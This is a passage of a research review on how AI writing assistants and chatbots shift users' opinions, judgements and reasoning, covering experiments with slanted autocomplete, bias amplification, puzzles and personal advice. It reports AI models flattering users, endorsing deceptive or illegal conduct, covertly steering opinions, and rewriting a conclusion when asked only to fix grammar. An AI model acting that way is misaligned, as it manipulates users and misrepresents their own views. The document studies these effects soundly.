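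In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that argued for the tests. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list, then wrote without it. Everyone then gave their opinion of the tests in a survey that included questions on unrelated subjects to disguise its purpose.

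People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. That is as if almost half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that it works partly by getting people to put its viewpoints into their own writing. The comparison supports this, but the difference could also come from when and how often people saw the arguments. The list appeared once, before they began writing, whereas the assistant kept offering arguments that fitted the sentence in progress. The difference might have been smaller if the same list had reappeared at every pause.

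About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. According to Dolan, their attitudes shifted as well. Williams-Ceci is more cautious, writing that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, so exposure "may be enough". The distinction matters because the average over everyone can shift even if the refusers' attitudes don't. If the overall shift were 0.45 points and 30 per cent of people hadn't moved, the rest would have moved by 0.64 on average. However, people who refuse suggestions are probably more opposed to them from the start, as in the social media study, so comparing refusers with everyone who wrote alone would make the assistant's effect on refusers look too small.

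### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative side depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

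Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. This is stronger evidence than the social media study's, because participants did not have to remember their earlier opinions. The two-way test therefore gives the same result for opinions as for texts. Science News reports that, across the study, about three-quarters of the people who used an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

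The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If it had four groups of equal size, each would have about 270 people. If changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 0.17 points either way. The experiment could then miss a reduction of a tenth of a point, but would almost certainly detect one that removed nearly all of a half-point shift.

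Warnings worked much better in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where the informed user knew how a flattering bot chooses its replies. A writer told only that an assistant is biased doesn't know which arguments it has left out, or how much to discount the ones it offers. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may need to see a warning beside the suggestions as they write.

### What might cause the change

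Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible mechanisms to Dolan. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as they would infer a stranger's. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind most easily afterwards. The experiments don't distinguish between these mechanisms, although each would call for a different remedy. If the arguments are just fresh in memory, the effect should fade within days, and reading the other side's case should counteract it. If people infer their views from what they wrote, they would probably have to write something else to undo the effect.

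Jakesch and colleagues also considered ordinary persuasion, in which the assistant supplies facts or arguments new to the writer. They thought it could not be the full explanation, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of changing gradually. But the assistant could offer a new argument at the writer's first pause, which weakens their reasoning.

In a later study, *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, including Jakesch and Naaman (2026), looked more closely at the writing process. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then showed each writer a replay of their session, with every suggestion in its original place, and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

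Writers often saw an AI suggestion before they had finished working out what they wanted to say. They then focused on deciding whether they agreed with it, and built on the suggestions they accepted. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. A writer can judge each suggestion honestly and still never consider what else they could have said.

The logs support this account. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had directly accepted. This could also explain how people who accept none of the assistant's words might still change their minds, since they can take up an idea and phrase it themselves. However, part of the association probably arises because the assistant continues the writer's text, which makes it more likely to suggest topics the writer was already approaching.

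The writers in the interviews felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. As on Loom, they really had this power, but only over sentences already on the screen, and the assistant had influenced which topics appeared there.

### How far the results reach

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to learn what such an assistant could do. They tested only one strength of slant in each direction, so their results don't show how much a mild slant would matter. Assistants' own leanings also vary with the topic and the kind of text, and may push the same writer in different directions on different days.

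The tasks were also short. The average participant in the social media study spent 5.9 minutes and earned $1.50. People may resist the assistant's influence more when they write under their own name about something they know well, and less when they have many emails to answer at the end of a working day. Because the shift was larger among people who wrote quickly, results from paid volunteers could overstate or understate the effect.

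Nobody knows how long the change lasts. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, and that repeated use over months might strengthen them. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. For an AI assistant to do this, the shift would have to last until polling day, affect votes and favour the same side in most users, and these experiments tested none of those conditions.

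### Assistants that nobody slanted

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use an unmodified GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in the number of essays that took neither side. Heavy users also reported more often that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

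It's unclear how much of this the assistant caused. The researchers randomised access to it, but participants decided how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 with access generated little or none of their text with it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay and also more likely to submit a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without it would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect by including people who hardly used the assistant.

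The second part of the study avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model to revise the same drafts using the same comments. They represented each version as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measured how far and in which direction each revision had moved from the original draft.

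The students made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made large revisions that mostly went the same way, into a region that contained none of the human essays. The models did this even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model told to fix grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

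The models moved the essays in the same direction, so their influence becomes clear only when their edits are compared with the students' own revisions. The distances reflect both style and meaning, so a large movement doesn't always mean that the argument has changed. The models also worked without the students, who might have rejected the edits, so the experiment doesn't measure how much change a writer would accept.

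*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a distortion that seems to go the opposite way. AI assistance made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions, which they particularly disliked. The two findings may be compatible. An assistant may argue more forcefully than the writer would when it is told which side they are on, but give a balanced essay when it is asked about an open question. In both cases, a writer with a mild opinion ends up with a text that doesn't express it.

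Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had classed 21 per cent of these reviews as AI-generated. The reviews classed as AI-generated gave scores that were a point higher on average, and put less weight on how clear and significant the research was. Reviewers who had a model write their reviews may have been more lenient anyway, so this comparison can't establish what the model changed.

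### Writers who become more alike

An assistant's influence can also be visible across a group of texts when it is hard to see in any one of them. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) summarises a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance widened the range of individuals' ideas but made the group's output less diverse. Other researchers found the same pattern in creative brainstorming. A writer in such a group could truthfully say that the assistant gave them new ideas, without knowing that it gave everyone else similar ones.

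An assistant's influence is easier to see across a group of writers than in one person's text. Suppose each person's style is a mixture of 70 per cent their own and 30 per cent the assistant's. Each text moves only 30 per cent of the way towards the assistant's style. The differences between writers also shrink by 30 per cent, but variance depends on the squares of those differences, so it falls to 49 per cent of what it was.

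AI suggestions push writers toward a common style that is closer to some writers' own than to others'. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a shift toward Western styles and a loss of cultural nuance. Writers whose style is already close to the assistant's can accept its suggestions with little change to their writing, while those from other traditions have to keep rejecting or rewriting them to keep their own style.

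Convergence alone doesn't show that people have lost control of what they care about. Someone who asks for help with a formal letter may want it to sound like other formal letters. Style may also matter less to them than the argument, but it matters a lot in a memoir or a eulogy, where sounding like the writer is part of the aim.

### When the feeling changes and the functions don't

Many trials of writing tools measure how much control or ownership people feel. This matters because people may stop using a tool that makes their work feel like someone else's. But people can feel more or less in control even when the tool's actual controls stay the same.

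Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, built three writing systems with identical functions, one presenting the AI as a partner, one as a tool and one as magic. They gave one version to each of 18 writers, half of them professionals, and interviewed them. The tool version changed where writers expected to have control, while the partner version drew attention to the AI's contribution to the ideas. The sample is too small to show how large these differences are, and the study did not measure influence on the text or on opinions. The interviews do show that an interface can change what people mean when they say they are in control.

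*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested a persona and a style control with 176 people. Each participant wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a style coach. Sense of ownership was the average of four ratings, including how responsible for the text the writer felt and how connected to it. On a seven-point scale, it was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, so the persona didn't prevent the drop. But each kind of help came with a different kind of document, which may explain some of the drop, since people might feel less attached to a project proposal even if they wrote it alone.

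The style control had a cleaner test, in which a random half of the participants supplied a writing sample and the system told the model to imitate its tone, formality and other features. This raised participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the model's share of the text by about five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, because suggestions in a writer's own voice can extend what the writer wants to express. That may be right when the writer already knows what to say and only needs the words. But if a suggestion contains an argument the writer hadn't thought of, the familiar voice could make it harder to notice that the argument came from the AI. The study measured feelings, effort, text quality and the share of AI text, but not whether anyone's opinion had changed, so we can't tell from it which case was more common.

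### Comments in the margin and questions from the assistant

Other designs change what the writer does. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that replies in a chat window with one that attaches comments to particular passages, as a colleague might in a shared document. Each of 22 people used both to revise other people's essays. In one task they corrected grammar, word choice and style, and in the other they improved the argument and structure.

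| | Chat | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste when correcting language | 199 | 35 |
| Share of the document changed when correcting language | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words per paste when improving structure | 186 | 69 |
| Average agreement with "I was in control" | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Average rating of mental demand | 52 | 81 |

Some participants pasted in a complete new version from the chat window after a quick read. Participants had to decide on each change when the suggestions came as attached comments, which they found harder. Their feeling of control matched a difference in behaviour, at least when they were correcting language, but when they improved the structure, the share of the document that changed did not differ significantly between the two interfaces.

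Attached comments would probably help writers catch the kind of unrequested rewriting that Abdulhai and colleagues found, because a reversed conclusion is easier to spot as a single proposed change than in a page of new prose. They help less with what the assistant leaves out, because the model chose which passages received comments, an average of 14.5 per task. Lou and colleagues' participants worked on other people's essays, so they had no argument of their own to defend, and the study did not measure attitudes.

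In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks writers about their goal and audience, offers choices of content, and invites them to contribute experiences and opinions before and during drafting. Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with this system and one with an ordinary chat-and-document set-up that used the same model. Sessions could last up to 75 minutes, far longer than those in the experiments on slanted assistants.

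With the questioning assistant, the students felt more ownership, thought they had expressed their own perspectives better, and had 2.2 times as many successful engagements. Outside readers also found more storytelling and personal experience in the resulting posts. But the assistant also led the process by proposing structures and suggesting when to move on, and a writer can add many personal details to an argument whose outline came from the model. The reported results cover the writers' feelings, their engagement and the finished posts, but don't show whether the questions made the writers' opinions more or less independent.

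### Forming a view before seeing a suggestion

The warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment are the only remedy among these that anyone tested against a shift in attitudes, and they failed. The interface trials show that designers can increase felt ownership or make editing more selective. Testing whether those gains protect a writer's opinions would take a different trial. Each interface would go to two groups, one using a model slanted toward one side of an issue and the other using a model slanted toward the opposite side, and researchers would record participants' opinions weeks before and weeks after. The better an interface protected opinions, the smaller the gap between its two groups would be, regardless of how its users felt.

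Such a trial could also measure how much people think the model contributed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a method for comparing how much AI text writers adopt with how much they believe they adopted. In a first pilot with five people, time limits led to short, superficial answers, so the researchers removed the limits and offered a bonus for fuller reflections. The pilot is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people write for only a few minutes.

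As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his. This fits what Bhat and colleagues observed, since the suggestions had the most scope to set the direction when writers had not yet finished thinking. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers choosing between teaching plans were less easily misled by AI when they had first judged the plans themselves. Choosing a plan differs from writing an essay, but these teachers, like Naaman, did their own thinking before they consulted the AI.

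An interface can enforce that order. *Borrowed or kept?* describes a trial in which the AI panel stayed hidden until the writer had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. Writers then had to compare their outline with the AI's material. The trial concerned how well people reason without help afterwards, not whether their opinions shift. But the design would suit an experiment with slanted assistants, because the outline records what the person meant to argue before seeing the AI's material.

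The high-street essayist could do the same on paper, noting a provisional view and the main reasons for it before asking for any continuations. That would help with the first draft but not with later editing. The students in Abdulhai and colleagues' collection also wrote their drafts without AI, yet an AI asked only to correct the grammar reversed a conclusion. A writer who starts alone still needs to compare the edited version with the original, sentence by sentence.

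## Experiments on judgement and reasoning with AI

Writers who note down their view before asking a model can use the note to check later whether the model changed that view, but not whether it also changed how they will judge the next question. Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for this second effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main experiments, people answered every question themselves before they saw the AI's answer.

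### A bias that people learned

In one experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces, which appeared for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new arrays, again evenly balanced. The network answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

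A new group of 50 people began the task without help and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. For the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33 per cent of the time. Their first answers changed too. The share that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last, and averaged 56.3 per cent overall.

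People gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they can't have been copying it. They had picked up its bias from earlier trials. Forming a view before consulting an AI, as Naaman does, therefore protects that view from the AI's next answer, but the AI's earlier answers can still influence it.

### Why noisy answers amplify a bias

The network became more biased than the people it learned from because it gave the most likely answer every time. Suppose that of 100 arrays, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy, and 30 are so balanced that people mostly guess. People call 60 per cent of the balanced arrays sad, and their mistakes on the others cancel out, so they answer "sad" 53 times. A network trained to match as many of their answers as possible does best by calling all 30 balanced arrays sad, so it answers "sad" 65 times.

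This effect can be larger when people guess more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this by replacing the human answers with two artificial sets, in each of which 53 per cent of the answers were "more sad". In one set, the answers were correct except for a few that had been switched to create the bias, and the network trained on it was no more biased than the set itself. In the other set, the answers were random. Nothing in the faces helped to predict them, so the network's best guess was always the more common answer, and it classified every array as "more sad".

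By the same reasoning, a program that sampled its answers in proportion to their probability would call only 60 per cent of the balanced arrays sad, reproducing the human bias without enlarging it. Base models normally work this way, but training on approval moves a model part of the way towards the network's behaviour.

### Human partners and false labels

To test whether people would also amplify the bias, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people who studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. These people answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Another 50 people did the task with these human answers in place of the network's. Two further groups saw answers under a false label.

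| Source of the answers | What people were told | Switched when the partner disagreed | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11.3% | No significant rise |

Whether people switched depended mostly on the label. They switched to human answers almost as often as to the network's if they thought the answers came from an AI. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the actual source. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learn the pattern in an AI's judgements faster because those judgements are less noisy than a person's, and that people may also expect an AI to be better at the task.

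### Good advice, and influence that people missed

The same kind of learning can help. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one made large errors in both directions. People again gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

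With the correct algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small part of the algorithm's own bias. Separate groups of 50 people worked longer with only one of these algorithms, and the effects grew. The average error fell by 3.6 points with the correct algorithm, and the average overestimate was 5.0 points with the biased one.

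Glickman and Sharot found that the biased algorithm harmed people's judgements as much as the correct one helped them, but people reported that the correct one had influenced them more. They rated the biased algorithm's influence no higher than that of the one with random errors. Anyone who relied on this sense of being influenced to decide when to be careful would have been more careful with the correct algorithm than with the biased one.

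This kind of learning can happen without a back-and-forth. Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85 per cent of the pictures were of white men. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's, people picked a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

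People's existing biases also affect how much an AI can influence them. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, had 782 people choose character traits to fit strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, but people adopted them less readily. The recommendations were on the screen while people chose, so the experiments measured immediate agreement, not the learned bias that Glickman and Sharot found.

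None of this shows how long a learned bias lasts. Judging faces after half a second is also very different from weighing evidence about a high street. Reasoning takes longer, so the person has more chance to notice a mistake.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking takes a few seconds, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

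In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it had the right answer and 32 per cent when it had the wrong one.

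People with access to the chatbot were 77 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, where a person hands over one well-defined part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained from maths problems, while calculators had not.

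The 80 per cent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided. Accuracy is a better measure, and it fell by 14 points across all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer, including those people attempted without opening the chat. If people who didn't open it did as well as people working alone, those who did open it solved only about 19 per cent, a drop of 27 points. The chatbot probably caused a smaller drop than that, since people may have asked for help mainly with puzzles they found hard.

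Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove a lack of scrutiny. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, and everyone who rejected it and solved the puzzle as having offloaded. But someone who checked the explanation and failed to find the mistake would have given the same answer as someone who never looked.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy whether or not the chatbot was right. Among regular chatbot users, accuracy fell from 80 to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct chatbot still did much better than unhurried people without one.

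In the third experiment, some people could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Ordinary conditions | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved with access to the chatbot | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
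| Followed right answers after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers after asking | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People who received money and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often and still accepted the right ones. This is a desirable change, because general suspicion of the chatbot would have made them reject both. However, they followed more than half of the wrong answers.

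Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together, so their results don't show which one helped. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less affected by them.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would withhold an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always answer wrongly.

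| How people got the AI's answer | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| On request, from prepared wrong answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
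| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore paid only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating under these rules was 38 without AI and 74 with it. If these ratings are close to probabilities, most people with AI were making a sensible bet, given what they believed. They could still decline, but the AI had changed the belief behind their decision.

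With money at stake, people were right 33 per cent of the time without AI and 17 per cent with it. That works out at a loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and between 1 and 3 cents without it, depending on whether the percentages include skipped questions. The payment rules set people's goal, so access to the AI clearly made them worse at achieving it.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, putting money at stake made people ask the AI slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10 to 17 per cent. Only the stakes differed between these groups, so the result suggests that money helps somewhat by itself. But unlike Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues also penalised wrong answers.

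One weakness of the design as a test of blind trust is that participants had no way of knowing the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on this AI can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was usually wrong. But a person whose own AI usually answers film questions correctly had some reason to expect a good answer here too. Three newer models that the researchers tried often got the questions right, apart from the hardest.

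### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

People often ask AI models about personal matters, such as whether to apologise to a friend, that are harder to settle than questions of fact. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. The Decoder gives the example of someone who asked about having hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

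The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people on how such replies affect the people who receive them. The 2025 preprint describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit readers had judged to be the poster's fault, then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

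| Flattering compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to make amends (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

"Making amends" combined three statements, about apologising, improving matters, and changing oneself so that it would not happen again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This may partly explain the difference. The AI could mislead someone by leaving things out, like the truthful flatterer in the models of delusional spirals.

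Neither comparison includes a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so it resembles ordinary use, but they compared it with a model instructed to find fault. Criticism may have made people more apologetic and so caused some of the gap, which would probably be smaller with a balanced adviser. A third group without any AI would show how much each model changed people's responses.

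It is also unclear whether the people who discussed their own conflicts should have apologised, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody heard the other side. Some people might have blamed themselves too much and benefited from reassurance. The experiment does establish that an instruction users could not see affected how they judged their own conduct and what they intended to do about it.

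People were no better at spotting this influence than those who worked with the biased algorithm. They described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. If people choose between models by how good the advice seems, as the ratings suggest, they will tend to choose the one that flatters them, even though they are free to stop using a model that gives bad advice. Companies that train models on such ratings have an incentive to make them flattering.

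### What people add to an AI's answer

All these experiments were designed to catch people being misled, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader picture by combining the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when that was the AI and better when it was the person. It also did worse on decisions than on creating content. Since those experiments, AI has become better than people at many more tasks.

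In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot was right half the time. Under ordinary conditions, people alone solved 42 per cent of the puzzles and people with the chatbot solved 50 per cent. When participants received money and feedback, people alone solved 64 per cent and people with the chatbot solved 63 per cent. In both conditions, people with the chatbot did about as well as the better of the two working alone.

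The participants could have done better. Because the chatbot was right at random, someone who always recognised the right answer when either party had it would have solved 71 per cent of the problems under ordinary conditions and 82 per cent with money and feedback. Doing so requires knowing which answers to reject. The experiments suggest some conditions that make this easier, though none is enough alone.

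*Answering first* gives the person something to compare with the AI's answer. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and when the AI disagreed, they kept their answer two-thirds of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before thinking, and they accepted four-fifths of the wrong answers it gave them. The tasks are too different for this gap to measure the benefit of answering first, but the gap is consistent with the trial with trainee teachers, who were harder to mislead once they had judged the plans themselves.

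*A result that is easy to check* helps only if people check it. The puzzles needed at most a few lines of arithmetic, yet people followed most of the AI's wrong answers. They rejected far more when they had a reason to care and learned after each puzzle how they had done. With the film questions, people had only their memories to check against, so being careful mostly meant declining to answer.

*Expertise* should help a person see that an answer is wrong. The intelligence test results in Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest this, but the test measured general ability, not knowledge of a subject. Expertise may also fade if people stop using it. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study that found a risk that doctors become worse at performing colonoscopies without AI after they have worked with it.

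### Telling deference from lost steering

A person who follows an AI's answer may still be in control. If someone wants to know whether closing the high street would hurt the shops, and has found that a model reads traffic studies more accurately than they do, accepting its answer serves their own aim. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational" where the AI's judgement is statistically better.

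Their first experiment shows how easily the two can look alike. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while someone who copied the chatbot every time, without reading the puzzle, would have solved about 50 per cent. Copying would therefore have been a reasonable way to get a higher score. In the third experiment, which offered money and feedback, people working alone solved 64 per cent, so copying would have been a poor strategy.

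Deferring to an adviser serves a person's aims if they have good reason to expect better results from the adviser than from themselves, and would stop deferring if that changed. If they would keep deferring regardless, they have lost some control. This test applies Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent to the human.

A score alone doesn't show which of these is happening. In an invented experiment with 100 questions, people get 60 per cent right on their own and see the correct answer after each question. The adviser is right on 80 per cent of the first 50 questions and 40 per cent of the rest.

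| | First 50 questions | Last 50 questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Never follows the adviser | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows only while the adviser is better | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The person who always follows the adviser and the person who never does get the same overall score. The third person follows the adviser for half of the experiment, but keeps control of when to do so. In practice they would score a little under 70 per cent, because they need a few questions to notice that the adviser has become worse.

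To tell these people apart, an experiment has to record several things:

- what each person was trying to achieve, before any advice
- what they would have answered alone, either from their own first answers or from a comparison group
- how reliable the adviser was, and what the person knew or could find out about this
- whether they followed it less after it became less reliable
- whether they checked its answers, for example by working through a calculation or asking for a source
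- how they judged similar questions afterwards without it

Each of the experiments here recorded only some of these. Shaw and Nave's comes closest to measuring reliability, since it compares how often people followed right and wrong answers. The difference was 8 points under ordinary conditions and 35 with money and feedback. Glickman and Sharot recorded what people thought before each piece of advice, so they could detect a bias that had spread to answers the AI had not yet advised on.

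In their study of personal advice, Cheng and colleagues measured people's opinions of their own conduct only after the conversation with the AI, and the reported measures don't include what people wanted from that conversation. A person who hoped to save a friendship and a person who wanted comfort after losing one could give the same flattering reply the same rating, even though only the second got what they wanted.

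## What records of real conversations show

Cheng and colleagues told their model in advance whether to flatter people or criticise them. In ordinary use no experimenter sets up the conversation, and people decide what to ask, how long to continue and whether to follow the advice. Chat logs record much of this, but they rarely show what the person would have thought or done without the model.

The largest study of real conversation logs comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations on the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 62 per cent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the rest used two other models of the same generation, so the results describe the assistants of late 2025.

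### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it makes any of these worse. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest.

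| What goes wrong | In the forest example | Rating of "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | The person comes to think that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland | The AI confirms delusions or supplies invented information |
| Distorted value judgement | The person knows what the forest is, but gives in to unnoticed pressure to put economic needs first | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
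| Distorted action | The person wants to protect the forest but is short of time, and has an AI draft a public comment that fails to say so | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

The same pressures could also push a person the other way, towards protecting land that they would have been willing to see cleared.

Under this definition, losing a skill to technology isn't disempowering in itself. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself either. But an effective person can still be disempowered, because they may be pursuing aims that someone else manipulated them into adopting.

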